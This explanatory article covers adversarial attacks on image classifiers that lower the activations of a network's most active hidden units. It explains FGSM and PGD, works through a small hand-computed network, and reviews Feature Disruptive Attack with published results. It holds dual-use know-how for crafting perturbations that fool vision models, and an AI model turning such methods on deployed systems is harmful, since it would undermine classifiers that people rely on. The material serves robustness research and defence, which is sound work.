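# Attacking neural networks by suppressing their most active hidden units

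## How the attack works and the ideas it uses

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". To do this, the network computes many intermediate numbers, some of which matter far more than others for any given picture. An attacker who can read these numbers can find the ones the label seems to depend on, then make small pixel changes that lower them. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the network often labels it differently.

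### Units, activations and gradients

A network computes in layers. The first layer takes in the pixels, each later layer takes in the numbers that the previous layer put out, and the last layer produces one score per class. The label is the class with the highest score. The layers in between are hidden layers, and their computing elements are hidden units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. One very common choice of function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero:

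a = max(0, w · x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, b is the bias, and w · x is the sum of each input times its weight. A ReLU unit adds nothing to the next layer when its activation is zero, so silencing a unit means pushing w · x + b down to zero or below.

In most image networks, a small set of weights slides across the picture and produces one activation at each position. These activations form a grid called a channel. Some attacks treat each value in the grid as a unit, while others treat the whole channel as one unit.

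Training sets the network's weights, which stay fixed afterwards. During training, backpropagation works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to compute how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The same calculation can continue back to the pixels, and it can start from any number inside the network, such as a class score, one hidden unit, or the sum of fifty units. The result is the gradient of that number with respect to the input, written ∇ₓ. It holds one value per pixel, the rate at which the chosen number rises as that pixel gets brighter. For a ReLU unit in the first layer, the gradient is w while the unit's weighted sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

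Computing such a gradient takes a few lines of code. *Neuron Attribution*, a documentation page for the network-interpretation library Captum, describes a function that returns the input gradient of one hidden unit. The function can also return the gradient of a sum of units, such as all those in a layer whose activations lie in a given range.

Researchers used these gradients to raise activations before anyone built the attacks described here. *Feature Visualization* (2017) starts from random noise and changes the image step by step until a chosen unit responds strongly, to show what the unit detects. Without constraints on the image, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that activates the unit but resembles no recognizable object, which the article links to adversarial examples. The attack instead starts from a real picture and makes a small change that lowers the units' activations.

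### The adversarial-example problem

Let x be a picture that the network labels correctly, and y its label. An adversarial example is a second picture x′ that satisfies

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, and label(x′) ≠ y

The perturbation budget ε is the most that any one pixel value may change. The allowed pictures form a box around x, called an L∞ ball. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common budget is 16/255, or about 6% of the range. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses this budget in its benchmark.

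*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the weighted sum w · x to explain why such small changes can matter. If the attacker raises each input by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative, every change increases the sum. The total increase is ε · m · n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if each weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the sum rises by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size moves it by roughly 0.03, because the terms mostly cancel. The argument is exact only for a linear model, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ReLU networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work. Reversing the signs of the changes lowers a hidden unit's value instead of raising it.

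Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, +1 or −1, so each pixel value moves by the whole budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph using ε = 0.007, about the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. The method was designed to be fast, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it does not search for the smallest change that works.

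Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with many small ones:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps and α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any pixel value outside the box to the nearest edge, xᵢ − ε or xᵢ + ε. Many versions begin at a random point in the box instead of at x. Taking several steps can work much better than taking one, because the attacker recomputes the gradient at each step and a gradient describes the network only near the picture at which it was computed. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM, which takes one step, fooled the attacked ResNet-50 on 49.2% of pictures, and ten steps with the same budget fooled it on 99.6%.

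PGD owes its reputation to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They measured the loss at the output, so their evidence does not show how well PGD lowers a hidden unit's activation.

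Researchers choose the step size and number of steps according to preference and available computing time. Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Perturbing the Phase*, describe a quarter of the budget as a common step size. *FlyHack* (2026), an attack on a model of the fly's visual system, uses 60 steps of a tenth of the budget each, although the loss levelled off within 20 steps in a pilot run. Every step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, estimate that the usual 20 to 100 steps take roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the picture once.

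### The procedure in four steps

To attack hidden units, the attacker keeps the PGD loop and changes what it optimises.

1. Run the picture through the network and record the activations in one or more hidden layers.
2. Choose a set S of units to lower. The simplest choice is the most active ones.
3. Add up the activations in S, compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the input, and move each pixel value a small step against it.
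4. Put every pixel value back within the budget, run the new picture through the network, and repeat until the label changes or the steps run out.

In symbols, with aⱼ(x) for the activation of unit j on picture x:

A(x) = Σ aⱼ(x), summed over the units j in S

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ A(xₜ)) )

The minus sign is there because the attacker wants to lower A. Once a ReLU unit reaches zero, its gradient is also zero, so later steps are computed only from the units that are still active. The unit can become active again if those steps happen to raise its input sum above zero.

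The attacker can choose S once, from the original image, or choose it again at each step. Choosing again probably matters most in the early steps. Hou and colleagues tracked the hidden activations of a ResNet-18 during an ordinary output-based attack and found that they changed a lot over the first few steps but barely changed after that.

Published attacks vary this method. The closest, *FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019), also raises the units that it does not lower. An attacker can also do serious damage without lowering important units. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) picks one hidden unit at random and uses PGD to drive its activation up towards a high target value. A version that drives up a selected group of units cut the accuracy of models it had not attacked directly by 48% on one set of aerial images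 and 60% on another.

### How it differs from attacking the output or editing the network

FGSM and PGD in their usual form are output-based attacks: they compute their objective from the final scores and push the correct class down directly. The hidden units change too, but only as a means to that end. The chain rule of calculus makes the relation between the two approaches exact. Let s be the score of the correct class, and take a hidden layer through which all information passes. Then

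∇ₓ s = Σ (∂s/∂aⱼ) · ∇ₓ aⱼ, summed over all units j in the layer

The factor ∂s/∂aⱼ measures how much the score would rise if unit j alone became slightly more active. An output-based attack on s therefore moves every unit in the layer in proportion to its effect on the answer. The four-step procedure replaces these factors with 1 for the units in S and 0 for all the others, so it ignores what the later layers do with each unit. If a very active unit counts against the correct class, lowering it helps the network, so the attack's success depends on the choice of S. Ganeshan and colleagues concede that highly active units may not all support the current prediction, but call the assumption that they do a usable approximation in practice.

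Someone who controls the network could silence units by setting their weights or activations to zero, without changing the picture. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats control over a model's parameters as a different capability from control over the inputs that a deployed model receives. Researchers also intervene on activations directly to study a network. *APEX* (2026), for example, adds random noise to hidden activations while the network runs. Editing activations directly can turn off one unit without changing its neighbours. The attacker described here can change only the pixels, and most pixels feed many units, so lowering one unit nearly always shifts others. Some units may not reach zero within the budget.

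### Why aim at hidden units

An output-based attack uses the better-informed gradient, but one reason to attack hidden units instead is to damage what the network represents, as well as the label it gives. Ganeshan and colleagues took pictures attacked with ordinary PGD and reconstructed an image from the activations deep in the network. The reconstruction closely resembled the one from the clean picture, even though the label had changed. Another system that uses those activations, such as a caption generator, could still recover much of the original content, which an attack on the hidden units tries to remove.

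Attackers also want perturbations that work on models whose internals they cannot inspect. They compute the perturbation on a model of their own, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers, or fools the target too. Using more steps to compute the perturbation can make it transfer less well. Wang and colleagues tested perturbations made on ResNet-50 against VGG-16. The single-step version fooled VGG-16 on 54.6% of pictures and the ten-step version on only 36.5%, although the ten-step version fooled ResNet-50 almost every time. The extra steps had apparently fitted the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate. Hidden features may be more widely shared between models. Networks of different designs often extract very similar intermediate features from the same picture, according to *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*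 (2026). *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) traces the idea of attacking features to work from 2018 that pushed a picture's intermediate activations as far as possible from their clean values. It says the reason for attacking features is to reduce overfitting to the surrogate.

Other researchers attack hidden units to test adversarial training, the best-known defence, which trains a network on attacked pictures. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reports that networks trained this way resisted changes to their pixels but remained highly vulnerable to changes in their hidden layers. The paper builds an attack that exploits this weakness. It performs about as well as PGD, so it is mainly useful for showing defenders what adversarial training leaves unprotected.

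### What the attacker can see

Researchers classify attacks by how much access the attacker has to the target model. A white-box attacker has full access, including to the model's weights, activations and gradients. A grey-box attacker has partial access. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, for example, the attacker has a public model but not the version that someone else has fine-tuned from it for a new task. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs, and sometimes can't do even that. White-box access is a strong assumption outside the laboratory, but NIST says the main reason to study it is to test systems against the worst case. The four-step procedure needs activations and gradients from the model it runs on, but that model can be a surrogate for the target.

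## A small network attacked by hand, and why one step is not enough

The four-step procedure is easiest to follow on a network small enough to compute by hand. This one has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

A = ReLU(3·x1 − x2)

B = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2)

score = A + B − 1.2

The network keeps its label as long as the score is positive. The input starts at (0.6, 0.2), and the attacker may move each value by at most ε = 0.4. So x1 can range from 0.2 to 1.0, and since inputs cannot go below zero, x2 can range from 0 to 0.6. At the start A is 1.6, B is 1.0 and the score is 1.6 + 1.0 − 1.2 = 1.4.

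### One large step, then two small ones

A is the more active unit, so the attacker lowers it. Its gradient is (3, −1), so a step against the gradient's signs lowers x1 and raises x2. Using the whole budget in one step moves the input to (0.2, 0.6), where A's weighted sum is 3 · 0.2 − 0.6 = 0 and A is silent. But the score is still 0.2, and the label has not changed. Raising x2 helped to silence A but also raised B from 1.0 to 1.4. Further steps against A have no effect, because its gradient is now zero.

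The attacker can instead take two steps of 0.2, picking the most active unit again before each step. The first step goes in the same direction as before but half as far, to (0.4, 0.4). A has fallen to 0.8 and B has risen to 1.2, so B is now the more active unit. B's gradient is (1, 2), so the second step lowers both inputs and reaches (0.2, 0.2). The score there is 0.4 + 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the label flips even though both units are still active.

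| Attack | Input reached | A | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.2) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| One step of 0.4 against A | (0.2, 0.6) | 0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Two steps of 0.2, both against A | (0.2, 0.6) | 0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Two steps of 0.2, against A and then B | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| One step of 0.4 against the score | (0.2, 0) | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

Smaller steps alone make no difference here, because two steps that both aim at A end exactly where the single large step did. The attacker succeeds by switching to B. This would work even after the failed large step, since a step of 0.4 against B from (0.2, 0.6), brought back within the budget, also ends at (0.2, 0.2).

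The last row of the table is evidence against the whole method, because an output-based attack does better. The gradient of the score is the sum of the two units' gradients, (4, 1), so the output-based attack lowers both inputs. A step of 0.4 would take x2 to −0.2, so the attacker clips it to 0. This single step brings the score to −0.4, the lowest that any input within the budget can give. The output-based attack does better because its gradient includes both units from the start, so it never lowers A by raising B. If the attacker had put both A and B in the set S, their sum would differ from the score only by a constant, and the two attacks would take the same steps.

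### A very active unit that does not matter

If we add a third unit, C = ReLU(4 − x1), with an output weight of 0, it starts at 3.4, more than twice as active as A, so an attacker who targets the most active unit picks C. Lowering C requires raising x1. At the limit of the budget, x1 is 1.0 and C has fallen only to 3.0, while A has risen to 2.8 and B to 1.4. The score has risen from 1.4 to 3.0, so the attack has made the label harder to change.

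Reselecting the unit to suppress at each step does not help, because C remains the most active unit throughout. Its activation is high because of its bias of 4, which does not depend on the input.

### How much silencing a unit can achieve

For units in the last hidden layer, a short derivation shows what activity does tell the attacker. Let wᵧᵢ be the weight from unit i to the correct class y, and wₖᵢ its weight to a rival class k. The correct class leads the rival by

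m = Σ (wᵧᵢ − wₖᵢ) · aᵢ + (bᵧ − bₖ), summed over all units i

where aᵢ is the unit's activation and bᵧ and bₖ are the two classes' biases. Suppose the attacker lowers unit i to a new value aᵢ′ and all other units stay as they were. The lead shrinks by (wᵧᵢ − wₖᵢ) · (aᵢ − aᵢ′). A ReLU activation cannot go below zero, so if the weight difference is positive, the lead shrinks by at most

aᵢ · (wᵧᵢ − wₖᵢ)

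This is why active units make attractive targets. Suppression can't reduce a unit already at zero, however large its weights, and can reduce a barely active unit only slightly. The weight difference matters just as much. If it is zero, silencing the unit changes nothing, and if it is negative, silencing the unit strengthens the correct class against that rival.

In the small network, the score serves as the lead, and the weight differences are 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Silencing A can therefore remove 1.6 from the score, silencing B 1.0, and silencing C nothing. Only A's 1.6 exceeds the starting score of 1.4, so silencing A would flip the label if B did not change. But B rose by 0.4, which left a score of 1.4 − 1.6 + 0.4 = 0.2, so the label did not flip.

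The budget sets a second limit. In the first hidden layer, the attacker can lower a unit's weighted sum by at most ε times the sum of the sizes of its input weights. For A that is 0.4 · (3 + 1) = 1.6, just enough to silence it. For C it is 0.4, so the attacker could not silence C even if it mattered. An attack that also raises units, like Ganeshan and colleagues', avoids the first limit because a ReLU activation has no upper bound. In earlier layers the first formula is only a rough guide, because later units switch on and off as their inputs change.

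### Why attackers take several steps

In the small network, A's gradient stays the same until A turns off. In a deeper network, it can change before then. Yu and Gao (2024) explain in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* that a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions. Within one region, the same units are on, and the network is exactly a linear function plus a constant. In the next region, at least one unit has switched, and the gradient can be different. The number of possible on-off patterns grows exponentially with the number of units, so the regions are typically tiny, and even a short step can leave the region where the attacker computed the gradient.

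This misleads a one-step attack most when the network was trained to resist one-step attacks. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe how such training can suddenly go wrong. Accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above accuracy on clean pictures, while accuracy under PGD collapses to nearly 0%. They tested one such network, trained with a budget of 8/255, using single steps of different lengths. A step of 2/255 cut its accuracy sharply, but a step of 6/255 in the same direction left it high because the longer step jumped over the inputs that the network gets wrong. When training went wrong, the cosine similarity between the gradients before and after the step, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, also dropped sharply towards zero.

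Networks trained on multi-step attacks vary too. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, followed PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The gradients at the start of the attack had an average similarity of 0.76 in a network trained with a budget of 0.1 and 0.20 in one trained with a budget of 0.2, so the latter's first gradient predicted the second poorly. The undefended network usually failed at the first step, which was a quarter of the budget long.

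Large undefended networks can also be fooled in a few steps. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended ResNet-50. Each step could change a pixel by at most a quarter of the 4/255 limit, so half of the pictures changed label before any pixel had changed by more than three quarters of that limit.

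There is also evidence that gradients stay nearly constant over longer distances than the tiny regions suggest. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir argue in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* that networks are almost linear at the distances where adversarial examples lie. They moved pictures in the direction of the gradient on adversarially trained networks, divided each path into 100 parts, and found that the gradient barely changed from one part to the next, although the small changes added up. This is compatible with Yu and Gao's account if a path crosses many boundaries and each changes the gradient only a little. Taking several steps then corrects for the accumulated change, and a single step may be enough on an easy picture.

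Even if the gradients were perfectly stable, the attacker would still have to watch the other units. A's gradient doesn't show that B will rise, so the attacker finds out only by running the new input through the network.

Units that are off at the start cause a different problem because they contribute nothing to the first gradient, even if they would come on during the attack and restore the score. Recomputing the gradient after each step accounts for units that have since come on, but it helps less with units that stay off. According to Yu and Gao, ordinary gradient steps rarely account for directions that would switch on a unit whose sum is exactly zero.

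Yu and Gao built an output-based attack that gives each unit's on-off state its own adjustable variable. They tested it on an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits. PGD fooled this network on 4.92% of pictures and the new attack fooled it on 27.93%, though each step of the new attack took about 17 times as long. The two attacks were about equally successful on networks without adversarial training, so silent units seem to be a serious obstacle mainly in defended networks.

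The last reason for iterating is the budget. When the attacker returns an input to the allowed range, the actual move differs from the gradient step, so the next step needs a new gradient. With a fixed step size, returning the input to the range can also make the attack loop. Suppose the attacker in the small network continues from (0.2, 0.2) after the label has flipped. B is the more active unit there, and a step of 0.2 against it ends at (0.2, 0) once the attacker has returned x1 to the allowed range. Now A is more active, and a step against A leads back to (0.2, 0.2), so the attack would alternate between these two points forever.

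Doldo and colleagues found that PGD often enters such loops on pictures for which it cannot fool the network. Each step depends only on the current picture, so the attack repeats itself once a picture recurs. Stopping at that point cut the computation by up to 96% and gave the same result for each picture. The same shortcut would work for an attack on hidden units, provided the step size is fixed and the attack uses neither randomness nor momentum (which carries part of each earlier gradient into the next step).

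### Repeating the step and choosing the units again

An attack can move the input repeatedly without choosing the units again each time. Ganeshan and colleagues move the input many times but choose which units to lower only once, from the clean picture. In the small network, this works if the attacker chose A and B together but fails if the attacker chose A alone. A large fixed set is more reliable than a single fixed unit because a rise in any unit in the set raises the sum that the attacker is trying to lower.

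An output-based attack in effect chooses its hidden units again at every step, because backpropagation recomputes each unit's weight in the gradient. In *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a drawback when the real target is another model, because the weights become more specific to the surrogate as the attack proceeds. Their attack therefore computes the weights beforehand and keeps them fixed, as an earlier attack called FIA does.

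Their results give this argument limited support. They computed perturbations on one detector of AI-generated images and tried them on five others. An output-based attack with momentum, which recomputes the weights, cut the attacked detector's accuracy to 21.0%, while FIA, which keeps the weights fixed, cut it only to 28.0%. FIA was clearly better on one of the other detectors, where it cut accuracy to 40.4% and the output-based attack cut it to 51.7%. On the other four, the two attacks were within 1.5 percentage points of each other.

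He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, take the opposite view: as the picture changes, weights computed from the original describe it less and less well. Their attack estimates the weights again at every step and adds the new estimate to a running total of the old ones:

βₜ₊₁ = λ · βₜ + gₜ

Here β holds one weight per unit, λ sets how much the earlier estimates count, and gₜ is the latest estimate, scaled so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1. He and colleagues tested the attack on nine image networks, using four of them in turn as the surrogate. Average success ranged from 85.7% to 97.7%, between 1.7 and 10 percentage points above FIA.

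The role of λ may explain part of the disagreement. With λ at zero, each step uses only the newest estimate, and the attack succeeded less often than with λ between 1.0 and 1.5. Updating the weights seems to work best when the attacker also keeps the old ones, which would reduce the influence of the surrogate's peculiarities at any one step.

Melamed and colleagues offer indirect evidence for choosing once. Their attack selects rival classes to push the picture towards, rather than hidden units. Two older methods, DeepFool and FAB, choose the class again at every step, while their attack chooses nine classes at the start and keeps them. In their tests it succeeded on every picture where AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for measuring robustness, did, and it ran about five times as fast on ImageNet. If a network is nearly linear along the attack path, an early choice should stay good.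 Whether that also holds for individual units is an open question.

### How little changes in the later steps

Hou and colleagues measured how quickly the activations in ResNet-18 settle during a ten-step attack. In the last four layers of the ordinarily trained network, the activations changed by 38% to 47% of their size at the first step, by 20% to 33% at the second, and by 7% to 10% per step from the fifth step on. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the activations in the same layers changed by 7% to 9% at the first step and by 1% or less per step from the fourth step on.

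The most active units would therefore probably stay much the same after the first few steps. But Hou and colleagues attacked the output, and an attack that repeatedly switches its target between units could keep the activations changing for longer.

Hou and colleagues write that the gradients also settle after a few steps, but their figures for the ordinary network do not support this. In its last four layers, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations was still changing by 53% to 74% per step from the fifth step on. Some of that may be a change in the gradient's overall size, which would not alter the ranking of units. Even so, a ranking by effect on the loss seems likely to go out of date sooner than a ranking by activity, which fits He and colleagues' argument for updating their weights.

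Ranking by activity also takes less computation. The forward pass at each step already yields all the activations, so choosing the units again adds almost no work. He and colleagues average each new estimate for their ranking over 30 altered copies of the picture, which adds about thirty passes to every step.

Hou and colleagues used the small late changes to reduce the computation in each step. When a layer's input has changed by less than a set threshold since the previous step, their attack reuses the layer's old output. They applied this to adversarial training and reported savings of up to 70% with no loss of performance, but their detailed results support a smaller saving. With 28% of the full computation, the trained network kept 43.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 48.8% for standard adversarial training. It matched standard adversarial training with 45% of the computation,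 a saving of 55%.

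## Feature Disruptive Attack (2019): lowering every unit above the average

Unlike the four-step procedure, Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA) lowers every unit whose activation is above an average, not just a short list of the most active ones, and raises the units below that average. Ganeshan and colleagues built it because output-based attacks seemed to change a network's label while leaving in place much of what the network had extracted from the picture.

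### What an output-based attack leaves in the hidden layers

Ganeshan and colleagues' evidence came from the reconstructions described earlier, which are made by feature inversion. The researcher adjusts a second image until it produces nearly the same activations in one layer as the first. Many images fit a deep layer's activations about equally well, so the search also has to favour natural-looking results. Ganeshan and colleagues inverted the layers of VGG-16 one at a time. Reconstructions from the later layers lost the picture's original content when it had been attacked with FDA, but not when it had been attacked with PGD.

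Reconstructions are hard to quantify, so Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu also measured how far each attack moved the activations that feed the final scores, using the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). In ResNet-152, PGD moved these activations by 0.49 on average and FDA by 0.81. In Inception-V3 the gap was much smaller, with 0.51 for PGD and 0.55 for FDA. With a larger budget, tested in the paper's supplement, *Supplementary for FDA* (Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu, 2019), a version of PGD that aims for the least likely class moved the activations slightly further than FDA on two of the five networks. How much of the picture remains in the activations after an output-based attack therefore depends a good deal on the network, the budget and the version of the attack.

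An older experiment supports the same idea. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) compared the units that were active before and after an attack on a network called CaffeNet. In the fifth convolutional layer, the clean and altered pictures shared 70% of the units active for either of them after an attack on the label, and 33% after an attack on the hidden activations. In the last hidden layer the figures were 39% and 12%, so the attack on the label had changed a lot by that point too. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the attack on the label looked for the smallest change that would work, while the attack on the activations could change the picture by as much as its limit allowed.

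### Earlier attacks on hidden layers

Sabour and colleagues, who first posted their paper in November 2015, did not try to silence anything. Their attack takes a source picture and a guide picture of something else, and makes the source produce the guide's activations in a chosen layer:

minimise ‖a(x′) − a(guide)‖² while no pixel value moves by more than ε

Here a(x′) is the list of activations in that layer, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a list. With a budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, CaffeNet gave the altered picture the guide's label for 95 of 100 random pairs, although the objective contains no labels.

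*Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017), from the same laboratory as FDA, raises activations instead of suppressing them. It starts from random noise and, without using any pictures, changes the noise to raise the average activation of every convolutional layer at once. Its objective is the sum of the logarithms of these averages, and FDA's objective has a similar form. The method produces a single pattern that an attacker can add to any picture. Adding it changed the label of 44% to 82% of 50,000 test pictures, depending on the network.

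In *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), Zhou, Hou and colleagues added a term to the usual output-based loss that pushes activations in many layers away from their clean values. They first took the square root of each activation's size, which reduces the influence of the largest ones, and found that this helped the perturbation transfer to other models. This is some evidence against concentrating on the most active units, at least when the target is another model.

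In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues returned to imitating a target picture, this time to fool models whose internals the attacker cannot see. On small pictures from ten classes, their attack on a DenseNet caused an unseen ResNet-50 to be wrong 91.4% of the time, 7.4 percentage points more than the best output-based attack they tried. The choice of layer strongly affected the result.

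These attacks either move a layer's activations towards or away from a reference, or raise them all. In each layer, FDA lowers the units above the average and raises those below it.

### The objective, step by step

In FDA, a unit is the value at one position in one channel of the grid. The attack uses the activations after every non-linearity in the network, such as a ReLU, and treats each of these layers the same way.

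1. Run the clean picture x through the network. At each position (h, w) in a layer, take the average activation across all the channels, C(h, w).
2. Put every unit whose activation is above the average for its position into the support set S. Units below the average form the rest, R.
3. Run the current picture x′ through the network and compute the length of the activations in S and in R, written ‖a(x′)‖ with the set as a subscript. This length is the l2 norm.
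4. Change the pixels so that the length for R rises and the length for S falls, return them to the budget, and repeat from step 3.

For layer i, the quantity that the attacker wants to raise is

Lᵢ(x′) = log ‖a(x′)‖_R − log ‖a(x′)‖_S

and the objective for the whole network is

J(x′) = − Σ Lᵢ(x′), summed over all the layers i

The attacker minimises J. The minus sign in front of the sum is easy to miss, and maximising J by mistake would strengthen the units in the support set and weaken the others.

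The attacker sorts the units only once, so a unit that starts in R stays there, and the attack keeps raising its activation even after it becomes very active.

Because each unit is compared only with others at the same position, S is not the set of the layer's most active units. A unit with an activation of 0.5 can be in S if the other channels at that position are near zero, while a unit with an activation of 3 can be left out where the average is above 3. S also has no fixed size, and it includes units that respond to the background as well as to the main object.

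Lowering every unit above the average makes sense as an attack if those units support the current label. Ganeshan and colleagues concede that "all high activations may not support the current prediction", and they never measure how many of the units they lower do support it.

### Which units the gradient moves

For example, suppose a layer has one position and four channels, with activations of 6, 3, 1 and 0. The average is 2.5, so S contains the units at 6 and 3, and R contains the units at 1 and 0. The length for S is √(36 + 9) ≈ 6.71, and the length for R is 1. With natural logarithms, L is log 1 − log 6.71 ≈ −1.90.

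Differentiating L shows how strongly the attack pushes on each unit:

∂L/∂aⱼ = −aⱼ / ‖a‖²_S for a unit j in S

∂L/∂aⱼ = +aⱼ / ‖a‖²_R for a unit j in R

The attack pushes down each unit in the support set in proportion to its activation, so it pushes the unit at 6 twice as hard as the unit at 3. This is close to simply targeting the most active units.

At the level of the activations, FDA usually puts more weight initially on strengthening the faint units in R than on suppressing strong ones. Raising the unit at 1 to 2 would increase L by 0.69, while lowering the unit at 6 to 5 would increase it by only 0.14. Even silencing the unit at 6 completely would increase L by only 0.80. In general, the total push on a group is 1 divided by the group's length, and R is usually the shorter group because it holds the weaker activations. The formula for R gives no push to the unit at 0, and a silent ReLU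 unit would pass no gradient back to the pixels anyway, so FDA can directly raise only units that are already faintly active. How this changes the pixels depends on how easily each unit responds to them.

The logarithms also prevent layers with large activations from dominating the sum. Multiplying every activation in a layer by ten adds the same amount to both logarithms, so L does not change.

### How much of the effect comes from lowering

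Since FDA both raises and lowers units, its success does not by itself show that lowering active units works. The closest thing to a test is a comparison in the supplement with a successor to Fast Feature Fool that, like its predecessor, only raises activations. Ganeshan and colleagues adapted this attack to work on one picture at a time and gave both attacks a budget of 8 and ten steps. FDA changed every label on all three networks tested. The adapted attack changed 99.9% of labels on VGG-16, but only 46.3% on the larger Inception-ResNet-V2 and 48.2% on PNASNet, which is also larger.

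Raising every unit is not enough on those networks. The attack may also need to lower some units, or it may need a contrast between the two groups, because raising all units also raises the ones that support the label. Testing a version of FDA that only lowers the units in S would help separate these explanations, but the published comparisons do not include one.

They do include different ways of drawing the line between S and R, all with a budget of 4 and five steps:

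| Dividing line between S and R | Fooling rate, Inception-V3 | Fooling rate, PNASNet |
|---|---|---|
| Average at each position (FDA) | 100% | 99% |
| Average of the whole layer | 100% | 99% |
| Median at each position | 95% | 100% |
| Median of the whole layer | 85% | 73% |
| Variance at each position | 48% | 49% |
| Variance of the whole layer | 47% | 51% |

With the average as the threshold, computing it separately at each position instead of over the whole layer made no difference to the fooling rate. Using the median of the whole layer gave a considerably lower fooling rate, possibly because the median is zero in a layer where more than half the units are silent. Every active unit then falls into S, the set of units to lower, and no faintly active units are left to raise.

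Using the variance as the threshold cut the fooling rate by about half, so the choice of threshold clearly matters. The variance is an odd choice, though, because it measures spread in squared units and activations are not squared. The comparison also doesn't show whether activity is a good sign of importance, because it doesn't include a support set of the same size chosen at random or by each unit's effect on the label.

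### Results on undefended networks

The main results cover image networks of the time, from VGG-16 to PNASNet, which was then among the most accurate. The test images came from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and match the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255, or about 1.6% of the range, and took five steps of size 1.

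Ganeshan and colleagues argued that the fooling rate alone does not show how much damage an attack does. An attack counts as a success even if it only changes the label from one breed of dog to a similar breed, or leaves the original label in second place. They therefore added two measures based on the network's ranking of all the classes from most to least likely. The new label's old rank is the wrong label's place before the attack, so a high number means that the network originally ranked that label as very unlikely. The old label's new rank is the original label's place after the attack. Both are averages over the pictures whose label changed.

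| Network | Fooling rate, PGD | Fooling rate, FDA | New label's old rank, PGD | New label's old rank, FDA | Old label's new rank, PGD | Old label's new rank, FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.9% | 97.8% | 57 | 433 | 308 | 455 |
| ResNet-152 | 99.5% | 97.7% | 21 | 413 | 247 | 380 |
| Inception-V3 | 99.2% | 99.8% | 62 | 550 | 525 | 669 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 94.2% | 99.6% | 75 | 493 | 314 | 488 |
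| PNASNet | 92.6% | 99.0% | 124 | 474 | 336 | 512 |

FDA had a slightly lower fooling rate than PGD on two networks and a higher one on three, with a clear lead on Inception-ResNet-V2 and PNASNet. Ganeshan and colleagues attribute PGD's weaker results on those two to vanishing gradients, because the gradient of the output loss shrinks as it passes back through many layers. FDA has a loss term in every layer, so some of its gradient passes through only a few layers before reaching the pixels. The advantage nearly disappears when the limits on the attacker are looser. With a budget of 8 and ten steps, PGD fooled PNASNet on 99.3% of pictures and FDA on all of them.

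The ranks show a larger and more lasting difference. FDA left PNASNet's original label at an average rank of about 500, roughly what shuffling the 1,000 classes at random would give. PGD left it at 336, and the label that replaced it had usually been fairly plausible before the attack. PGD can instead be aimed at the least likely class. On VGG-16, this gave replacement labels whose rank before the attack averaged 540, compared with 433 for FDA, but the original label fell only to 218, and the fooling rate was 93.8%.

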